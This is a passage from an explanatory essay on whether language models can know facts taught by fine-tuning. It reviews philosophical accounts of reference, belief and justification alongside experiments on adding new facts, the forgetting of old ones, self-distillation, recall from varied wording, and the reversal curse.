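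Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that training text is more than bare form, because its words have a history. They imagine Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. His beliefs therefore can't connect the name to Peano. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anybody.

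This view, called externalism, also weakens one of Bender and Koller's points against the octopus, that it could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet when they say "elm" they refer to elms, because they defer to people who can tell them apart.

Luke's position is close to that of a model fine-tuned on a single statement. He can now be wrong about Peano, but he doesn't know anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer, since it is debatable whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. They also leave aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to things. The words in a printed encyclopedia refer too, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia knows anything. Their argument also raises a problem for experiments on invented facts. The name "Ada Lindqvist" has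 no history that leads back to a real architect, so training a model on it doesn't connect the model to a real person.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that history and deference don't fully determine what words mean. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that every use of language depends on intentions in some such way, and that models have none. They conclude that models' outputs have no meaning, although people can still gain knowledge by reading them.

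Part of their case for denying that models have intentions is that text-only training gives a model no information about the things that words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) dispute this in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network's data includes sights, sounds and movements, but it has no more direct contact with the world than a text-trained model, because both learn only from records that people left behind. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding sensory data can't be what makes a representation refer to something.

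In a 2026 Brains Blog summary of the argument, the same two philosophers set out two conditions they think are enough. A state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, however indirectly, and training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed. Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. For the second, they point to fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy. Such training preserves the internal states that help a model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

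Fine-tuning on testimony differs because success means matching the document. If the harbour archive wrongly credited Lindqvist, a state that tracked the archive's wording would lower the loss, and a state that tracked the real designer would raise it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks the position of the pieces, and researchers have found models that do this. Who designed a lighthouse constrains what people write much less strictly. A stronger defence is that fine-tuning on documents draws on concepts, such as "designed" and "lighthouse", that other training has already connected to the world.

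*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees with the argument that the relevant kind of grounding is a connection to things in the world, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this comparison, because they say that a grounded state is probably not enough for knowledge or understanding.

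### Whether the model or a character believes

Even if a model's words refer to the lighthouse, the model might not believe what it says. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an actor with no self apart from its roles. They call the model and its surrounding software a simulator, and the characters it plays simulacra. A character can appear to believe things, but in their view it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the system playing it. On this view, a model fine-tuned on the archive would have learned to play someone who thinks that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse.

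One reason for the caution, according to Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), is that simple chatbots lack the means to "participate fully in the human language game of truth". In that paper's account, talk of belief becomes more literal as developers give systems ways to consult the outside world. On this view, a search tool or a camera does more to make a model a believer than any amount of fine-tuning on testimony, which adds text but no way to check it. Shanahan doesn't want to ban the vocabulary, though, and *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that framing behaviour as role play permits it with "a degree of impunity".

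The comparison with acting doesn't explain where the model gets its facts. An actor can play a historian of lighthouses because a scriptwriter looked up the facts. A model that plays the historian well when answering unscripted questions must be drawing on facts stored in its weights. That stored information is a natural candidate for what the model believes, whatever one says about the character. The case is stronger if the information also shapes how the model plays other characters. For instance, to play a tourist who has never heard of Corran, the model has to leave the information out, and to play a liar, it has to contradict it.

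Some philosophers are more willing to apply human categories to machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the claim that models' words refer. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, they think standard theories of reference don't apply to models because of the theories' "crippling anthropocentric biases." One could similarly argue that a theory of belief is wrong if it requires a believer to have a human kind of life. Others hold that chatbots make assertions. Freiman and Miller argued in 2020 that an airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether a person or a computer makes it, so either both should count as assertions or neither should.

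Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that successful human assertion depends on cooperation. A cooperative speaker gives proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out, which is a form of respect, and people owe respect in return to anyone who shows it to them in a joint enterprise. Almotahari holds that nobody owes current models this respect, so they can't be showing it and therefore can't assert anything in the full human sense. The premise that nobody owes them respect is the most contestable, and the argument assumes it. Anyone who thought that models did show such respect would presumably conclude that people owed them some. Even if the argument succeeds, it mainly concerns models as speakers. A model learning from testimony is a listener, and people who can't give their word to anyone may still know a great deal.

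### Reliable processes and good reasons

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism is the theory of justification most favourable to models. Hila quotes Goldman as saying that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that caused it produces true beliefs. Perception and memory count as reliable. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend it.

Suppose 98% of the statements in the harbour archive are true, and a model fine-tuned on the archive comes to accept almost all of them. If the process is "learning from the harbour archive", it is reliable, and the model's belief about Lindqvist is justified. But if the process is "learning whatever a developer puts in the training set", its reliability depends on what developers choose, and researchers who deliberately implant falsehoods use the same process. Reliabilists have trouble saying which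 description is right, a difficulty known as the generality problem. It arises for people too, since a child taught by a good teacher can be described as learning from a good teacher or as believing adults.

Hila accepts that knowledge requires reliability but denies that reliability is enough. Knowledge in the fullest sense, which Hila calls reflective knowledge, also requires access to the reasons that make the belief well founded. Someone who has followed the proof that transfinite numbers exist knows it in this sense, unlike someone who merely trusts mathematicians. Hila still allows people to rely on others for most of their beliefs, as long as they keep assessing how reliable those sources are. Hila thinks models have something like what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process without an understanding of why it is reliable. In Hila's view,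 models pass on information that people have already reasoned through, but they can't evaluate evidence or explain why what they have learned is well founded.

The claim that models cannot evaluate evidence is out of date. Current models can find mistakes in proofs and change an answer when a document contradicts it. Hila's other point is harder to dismiss. A fine-tuned model asked why it credits Lindqvist can easily give a plausible answer about building records, whether or not any building record influenced it. People also invent reasons for beliefs they picked up in other ways, but they can often remember who told them something. A fact like this one has no proof to retrace, so the reason to believe it is mostly that a trustworthy source said so. Reflective knowledge from testimony would therefore require a model to retain where a claim came from and have some sense of how reliable the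 source was.

### Five definitions and the platypus

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions that researchers could apply to a model. Four of them require the model to "believe" a statement p, which means giving p high confidence compared with the alternatives to p. The account that treats knowledge as basic has no such requirement. The five definitions are:

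- **True belief**, after Crispin Sartwell. The statement is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies it is false.
- **Justified true belief**, after Robert Nozick. The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification that people can at least partly interpret, such as a sound chain of reasoning or a training document that states p.
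- **Knowledge as basic**, after Timothy Williamson. Knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. For a model, Fierro and colleagues render this as having p in a "knowledge bank".
- **Virtue**, after Linda Zagzebski. The statement is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates whatever caused the belief.
- **Prediction**, after J. L. Austin. The model probably meets the true-belief standard for p and for the consequences of p that are relevant to the matter in hand.

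Fierro and colleagues tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. Asked directly, the model answered that they are, and that they have fur, as mammals should. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed features of mammals, stated that platypuses have several of them, and added that monotremes are mammals that lay eggs. From this they conclude that the model knows the statement in the justified sense. They also say that it passes the predictive definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is correct in most cases. They didn't test the virtue definition on this example, and they advise against using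 the knowledge bank, since on its simplest reading a model would know every statement it produced.

Failing the true-belief definition is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that most mammals don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so a strict reading of the definition would leave people with almost no knowledge. Passing the justified definition is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the model produced its explanation on request. The explanation shows that the model can support the claim, but not that this support is why it originally gave the answer.

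In the lighthouse example, the predictive definition comes closest to usable knowledge. It would require a fine-tuned model to conclude, for example, that Lindqvist designed at least one building, but not to work out every remote consequence. It doesn't require the model to keep its answer when a user contradicts it. The virtue definition is closer to source sensitivity. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing it by tracing an answer to the training data behind it, then checking whether the model's internal states distinguish reliable from unreliable data. A model that trusted every document equally, as Lackey's infatuated Quinn trusts his friend, would fail this test.

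### What philosophers and computer scientists said in 2024

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half identified as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which a scientist establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements based on the five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

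| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The definition closest to how researchers usually test models was therefore unpopular with philosophers. The survey's wording may partly explain this. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about prediction misled some people, and the statement about true belief left out the requirement to believe what follows from one's beliefs. Philosophers also rejected the statement that knowledge is basic almost unanimously, but they may have been objecting more to how the survey worded Williamson's theory than to the theory itself.

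11% of the philosophers said that language models have knowledge now, and 54% said they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, although respondents may have been thinking of animals.

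Fierro and colleagues suggest that the philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models because they favour slightly different definitions. That can't fully explain the disagreement, since the two groups liked the virtue definition about equally and still differed threefold on whether models know anything now. They may also have had different ideas of what models do. Most computer scientists reported a better understanding of language models than the philosophers did, and most philosophers reported a better understanding of epistemology.

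The figures are weak evidence of what either profession thinks. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts at other universities, and people with strong views on the subject were probably more likely to reply. The 11% is about six philosophers, and the 34% is about thirteen computer scientists. Even in a random sample of 38 people, 34% would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. The respondents also judged the models of 2024 or earlier, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

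### Which disputes an experiment could bear on

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating the most deflationary account of a model as a null hypothesis that evidence could refute. Their example is "Blockhead", based on a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which answers every question by looking up a reply its programmers stored in advance. Most philosophers agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it talked. The equivalent for fine-tuning is a model that has stored the sentence about Lindqvist and retrieves it when a question looks similar enough. If a model correctly answered questions that nothing in its training data answered, that would count against this account of it, and also against the octopus story as a prediction about behaviour.

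Experiments can also inform parts of the dispute about belief. Researchers can fine-tune a model on the claim and then have it play an archivist, a tourist and a liar, to test whether it draws on the same information in all three roles. They can also alter an internal state and see whether the answers change, though this doesn't settle which internal states should be called beliefs. Reliability is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to take the claims a model accepts from a given kind of source and count how many are true.

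Two language models might respond identically to every test even though their words refer to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen retell a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's that shows how. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before either planet has discovered chemistry, their libraries could contain exactly the same text. Two models trained on those libraries in the same way would have identical weights and give identical answers. If externalists are right and models' words do refer, one model's "water" would still refer to H₂O and the other's to XYZ.

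An experiment also could not settle how much justification knowledge requires. Suppose researchers established that a model had learned about the lighthouse from a reliable archive, could reason from the claim, and had kept no trace of the claim's source. A reliabilist could say that the model knows who designed the lighthouse, and Hila could say that it has animal knowledge at best, even if both accepted all the researchers' findings.

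## Experiments on teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

If a model can't recall a fact after training on it, it doesn't know the fact, even if knowledge requires little justification. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but that the model often loses some old ones in the process. They have also shown that a model may be unable to use a fact it has seen in only one wording. These experiments came after a common view in 2023 that fine-tuning added few facts and mostly changed a model's style.

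### The view that fine-tuning mainly teaches style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained Meta model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. Most were questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, but the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time.

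Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when it responds to people. If that is right, fine-tuning a model on the sentence about Ada Lindqvist and the Corran lighthouse should teach it little beyond the style of people who write about lighthouses.

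The experiment shows that a thousand examples are enough to teach a model to answer like an assistant. It doesn't establish the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the researchers chose the examples to teach a style and measured which answers people preferred. They didn't test whether other examples could teach the model new facts. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that such studies show how far superficial methods can go but not how much of alignment is superficial. The hypothesis is also vague. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), it leaves "knowledge" undefined, and its supporters have defended it with different arguments, some about how few examples a model needs and others about how few weights have to change.

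In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues came closer to testing whether facts transfer. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving the models did no better than before, and sometimes worse. In one example, a model copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, explaining the difference between two machine-learning methods in a tidy, confident list in which every item was wrong.

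The same researchers had much more success with a narrower training set. They used ChatGPT to write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of a standard quiz dataset, and a model fine-tuned on these improved a great deal on that dataset. Some of the gain may have come from practice at answering short questions, since the model could already have had many of the facts. To separate the effect of practice from the learning of new facts, a researcher needs to know which facts the model had before fine-tuning.

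### Sorting facts by whether the model already knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on new facts. They built short questions from Wikidata, a public database, and put each one to the model with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's "greedy" answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They used the 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

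| Category | What the model does | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers are right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

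The "unknown" label seems accurate. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model still answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions and answers each, varying the share of unknown facts. The model's accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly. Fine-tuning had therefore added the new facts, at least in the sense that the model could answer the questions it had trained on.

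The cost showed up on test questions that didn't overlap with the training set. The model could answer these only from what it had learned in pretraining, so the researchers treated a fall in accuracy as a sign of hallucination, by which they meant a wrong answer to a question the model could previously answer. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. When half of a training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with that mixture did fall by about that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. The damage was much worse when every training example was unknown, with accuracy on highly known facts falling from 95.6% at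 the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

Unknown examples did almost no harm if training stopped early, because the model had hardly begun to learn them. Early stopping is therefore a poor remedy when the goal is to teach the model those facts.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded, in agreement with Zhou and colleagues, that models gain most of their factual knowledge in pretraining. They also concluded that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Peak accuracy was 40.5% after training on "highly known" facts and 43.6% after training on the same number of "maybe known" facts. The format was identical, so the choice of facts changed how well the model used the knowledge it already had.

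In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2-7B only on facts in the "maybe known" category and tracked how its knowledge of individual facts changed. About half of the 36,897 facts in that category became highly known. Of 71,855 unknown facts, none of which were in the training set, about 3% moved up to "maybe known" or better. Li and colleagues suggest that the model worked some of these out from related facts. It may instead have already known them and become better at recalling them, in which case they were mislabeled as "unknown". About a fifth of the facts that had been highly known dropped to a lower category. Random variation between tests accounts for some of these changes, but the losses suggest that a model can forget facts even when nothing in its training set is entirely new to it.

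The 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues used one model and one-line answers, but its main result has since held more widely. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that also found more hallucination after training on unfamiliar facts in long pieces of writing and in ordinary instruction data.

### Why learning new facts causes errors about old ones

One explanation, which the AI researchers John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg had proposed before these experiments, is that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make claims without evidence. Someone who writes that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse may have seen the building records, but a model that has never come across the lighthouse has no information about who designed it. When trained to give her name, the model can lower its loss by storing this one fact, but also by becoming more likely to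 name some architect whenever a question asks for one. After many such examples, it answers as confidently as a well-informed writer even when it lacks the relevant information.

Two of Gekhman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. First, learning unknown answers to questions such as where a place is located also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Second, when the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy no longer declined with longer training. At its peak, the model trained this way answered only 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all the questions, compared with 43% for a model that always answered, so it had also become overcautious.

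Neither result rules out the simpler explanation that learning new facts damages the storage of old ones. A model trained to answer "I don't know" learns no new facts, so under this explanation, too, its old ones should remain intact. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately counted forgetting as hallucination and didn't try to separate the two.

#### Damage by type of fact

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied where the errors occur. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, about 2,000 of these people through biographies in up to 50 different wordings, and withheld the other 1,000 biographies. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact, using known people for three types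 and unknown people for the fourth. Finally, they tested it on known people left out of the fine-tuning.

When the birth-year questions in fine-tuning were about unknown people, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. The other types of fact showed the same pattern. Even a few unknown facts reduced accuracy severely if the training set contained no known facts of the same type, but much less if it did. Some of the drop may occur because a model that sees only unknown birth years in fine-tuning gets no practice at recalling known ones.

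The errors also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. The researchers trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number, and tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. A general habit of baseless assertion should not depend so much on phrasing. If the model does learn a habit, it is closer to guessing when a question is worded like the ones in its training.

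Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. Training that held the attention layers' outputs steady reduced the errors, which suggests that attention is part of the cause. But on some tests the weight on names fell further even as accuracy improved, so the drop in weight can't fully explain the errors. Putting known facts at the end of training also helped, and took less computation. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data worked less well.

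Dang and colleagues trained for three passes but describe 20 as enough for the model to learn most of the new facts, so much of the harm came before it had learned them. In the earlier study, PaLM 2-S suffered little until it had learned the new facts. The facts that the small model forgot had themselves been added recently, which may have made them easier to lose.

#### The case for forgetting

The best evidence for the storage explanation comes from a team that included Gekhman and was led by Guy Kaplan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left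 the unknown facts out of the training, accuracy didn't fall.

They then tried two remedies. One was to freeze most of the network and update only the attention layers. The other, self-distillation, keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning, after it has learned the format but before it has learned new facts. Training then penalizes the model when its next-token probabilities move away from the copy's.

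| Training method | New facts recalled | Old facts still recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none taught | 95.8% |

Freezing protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it is useful only when a developer wants to change a model's manner. Self-distillation matters more for learning from testimony, because it lets a model take in thousands of new facts and keep nearly all of its old ones. It worked about as well on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But the test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy just 2.6 points, or about six questions,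 below where the model had started.

To find out why forgetting happens, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and training were otherwise the same, and the model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after training on a million place-like names, but by no more than 4 after training on a million random labels. In tests with 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried two kinds of name in between. Forgetting rose steadily as the model's internal representations of the new names became more similar to those of real cities.

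They explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to a direction for each answer. In a simplified version of this memory, learning one new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The angle brackets are dot products, which measure how far two vectors point the same way. η is the learning rate, u_y is the direction for answer y, u_a is the direction for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average direction of the answers the model was predicting. The last term is the overlap between the new subject's key and the old one's. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model toward placing Milan in Greece, in proportion to how much its keys for "Bergadena" and "Milan" overlap.

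The pushes from many new facts partly cancel, since they favour different countries. The accumulated push depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. A hundred times as many facts with a tenth of the overlap would do the same damage, which helps to explain why a million random labels did so little. The model forgets an old fact when the accumulated push exceeds the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer, so it should forget the facts it holds less firmly first. As expected, accuracy in the two larger models fell by 18 to 19 points on "maybe known" facts, compared with 11 to 12 on highly known ones. This explanation predicts which facts are more at risk, but not how many the model will lose.

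This is hard to reconcile with a general habit of baseless assertion, because the random labels gave the model just as many examples of answering questions without any basis. It doesn't rule out a narrower habit, though. The model might learn to guess about things with names like "Bergadena" but not about things with names like "Loc_fcfb46ee", much as it did with similar wordings in Dang and colleagues' experiment.

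The result is also limited because the test used only questions the model had previously been able to answer. It therefore measures forgetting, but not whether the model became more likely to make up answers to questions it could never answer. Fine-tuning could cause both problems, and self-distillation might fix only the first. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that training may damage the model's ability to recall a fact while leaving the fact in its weights.

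### Facts that a model has memorized but can't recall

Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. fine-tuned their models on questions and answers. Most human testimony is prose, and a model can learn a piece of prose almost perfectly without being able to answer questions about it.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found that models can memorize facts about people and still fail to answer questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and then asked about the other half. Given the preceding text of a biography, the models could predict the start of each fact with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7%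 of the questions about the second group correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes through the data.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It was 41% when only the wording differed and 70% when only the order differed, so varying the order mattered at least as much as varying the wording.

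To find out why, the researchers trained probes to read a person's employer from the model's activations at each point in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe was right only 2% of the time just after the name, and nearly always right just before the employer appeared. The model had linked the employer to everything that came before it, in effect learning that someone born on a certain date who went to a certain university works at Meta. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. With varied biographies, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

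If every document about Ada Lindqvist mentioned the lighthouse after the same account of her childhood, a model might associate the lighthouse with that account rather than with her. It would then fail to recall the fact in new wordings, the least demanding test of usable knowledge, even if its loss on the sentence about the lighthouse were close to zero.

Two further results suggest that the ability to recall facts is partly a general skill. When only some of the people had varied biographies, the model became much better at answering questions about the rest. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

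Large pretrained models have already been trained on many descriptions of the same things and many questions with answers, so they should learn more from a single document. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, found that they do, to a limited extent. They trained Meta's Llama-2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films of 2023, most of which were too recent to be covered in its original training data. Scores on questions about the films rose from 9.5% to 27.6% for the version with 7 billion weights and from 17.2% to 41.7% for the version with 70 billion. Further training on questions about other films raised these scores to 30.3% and 46.4%. With the article in the prompt, the models scored 72% and 78%, so even after training they missed many questions that they could answer when given the text.

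The smaller model had trained until it could predict the articles almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues call this gap between predicting a text and answering questions about it the "perplexity curse", after the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't give it in the other. One cause is that people don't repeat the subject's name in every sentence they write. The article on *Oppenheimer* says that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without repeating the title, so the model has to connect her to the film across the rest of the text. Training on questions before the documents raised the larger model's score from 46.4% to 62.7%. Longer training on the documents also helped the smaller model, but made it lose some of its older knowledge.

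Small models trained from scratch therefore recall almost none of the facts they were given in only one wording, while larger pretrained models recall a fair share. Varied wording doesn't guarantee recall. Dang and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-weight model 5 to 50 versions of each test biography, and after fine-tuning on known facts it still correctly answered only 44% to 65% of questions about the biographies. The largest model in these experiments, Llama-2 70B, dates from 2023, and the leading models of late 2026 may learn more from a single document.

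Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important texts in several ways before training, and note that the small model doesn't need to have learned the facts. Five versions of one archivist's letter could make it much easier for a model to recall that Lindqvist designed the lighthouse, without adding any evidence that she did.

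## Experiments on whether a model can reason from what it was taught

A model that has learned that Ada Lindqvist designed the Corran lighthouse should be able to answer when asked who designed the lighthouse. If it also knows that the lighthouse is granite, it should be able to infer that Lindqvist designed a granite building. Experiments since 2023 have found that fine-tuned models are often bad at such inferences, known as latent generalization, even when they recall the training statements almost perfectly. The same models usually succeed when the statements are in the prompt.

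### The reversal curse

The best-known failure is also the simplest. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description that fitted nobody else, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be turned round. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results on new wordings:

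| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the reversed questions gave the model a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama model from Meta failed too, and a larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help. But when Berglund and colleagues put the original sentence in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed nearly every fact correctly. The models could therefore make the inference, but not from what they had learned in training.

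The training loss may explain this failure to reverse facts. After "Ada Lindqvist designed the Corran", training raises the probability of "lighthouse", which changes how the model processes her name. That step doesn't reward the model for recalling her name from the lighthouse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. When the training set contains only forward facts, the weights that would have to store the reversed facts end up at zero.

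Swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a valid conclusion. "Lindqvist is an architect" doesn't imply that any given architect is Lindqvist. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its inverse, such as "designed" and "was designed by". The descriptions of the invented celebrities can be validly reversed because each was meant to fit only one person.

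There is weaker evidence that the problem affects real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. Berglund and colleagues could not see what GPT-4 had trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training showed the same asymmetry.

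### The same material in training and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two ways of learning more systematically. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. Besides the invented celebrities, they used three datasets built from nonsense words, so that the model could not draw on anything it had learned in pretraining:

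- **Comparisons.** The model learned 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", then chose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- **Syllogisms.** Each of 69 training examples gave two premises, such as that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The model had to pick the conclusion, here that all troff are yomp, from six possible statements.
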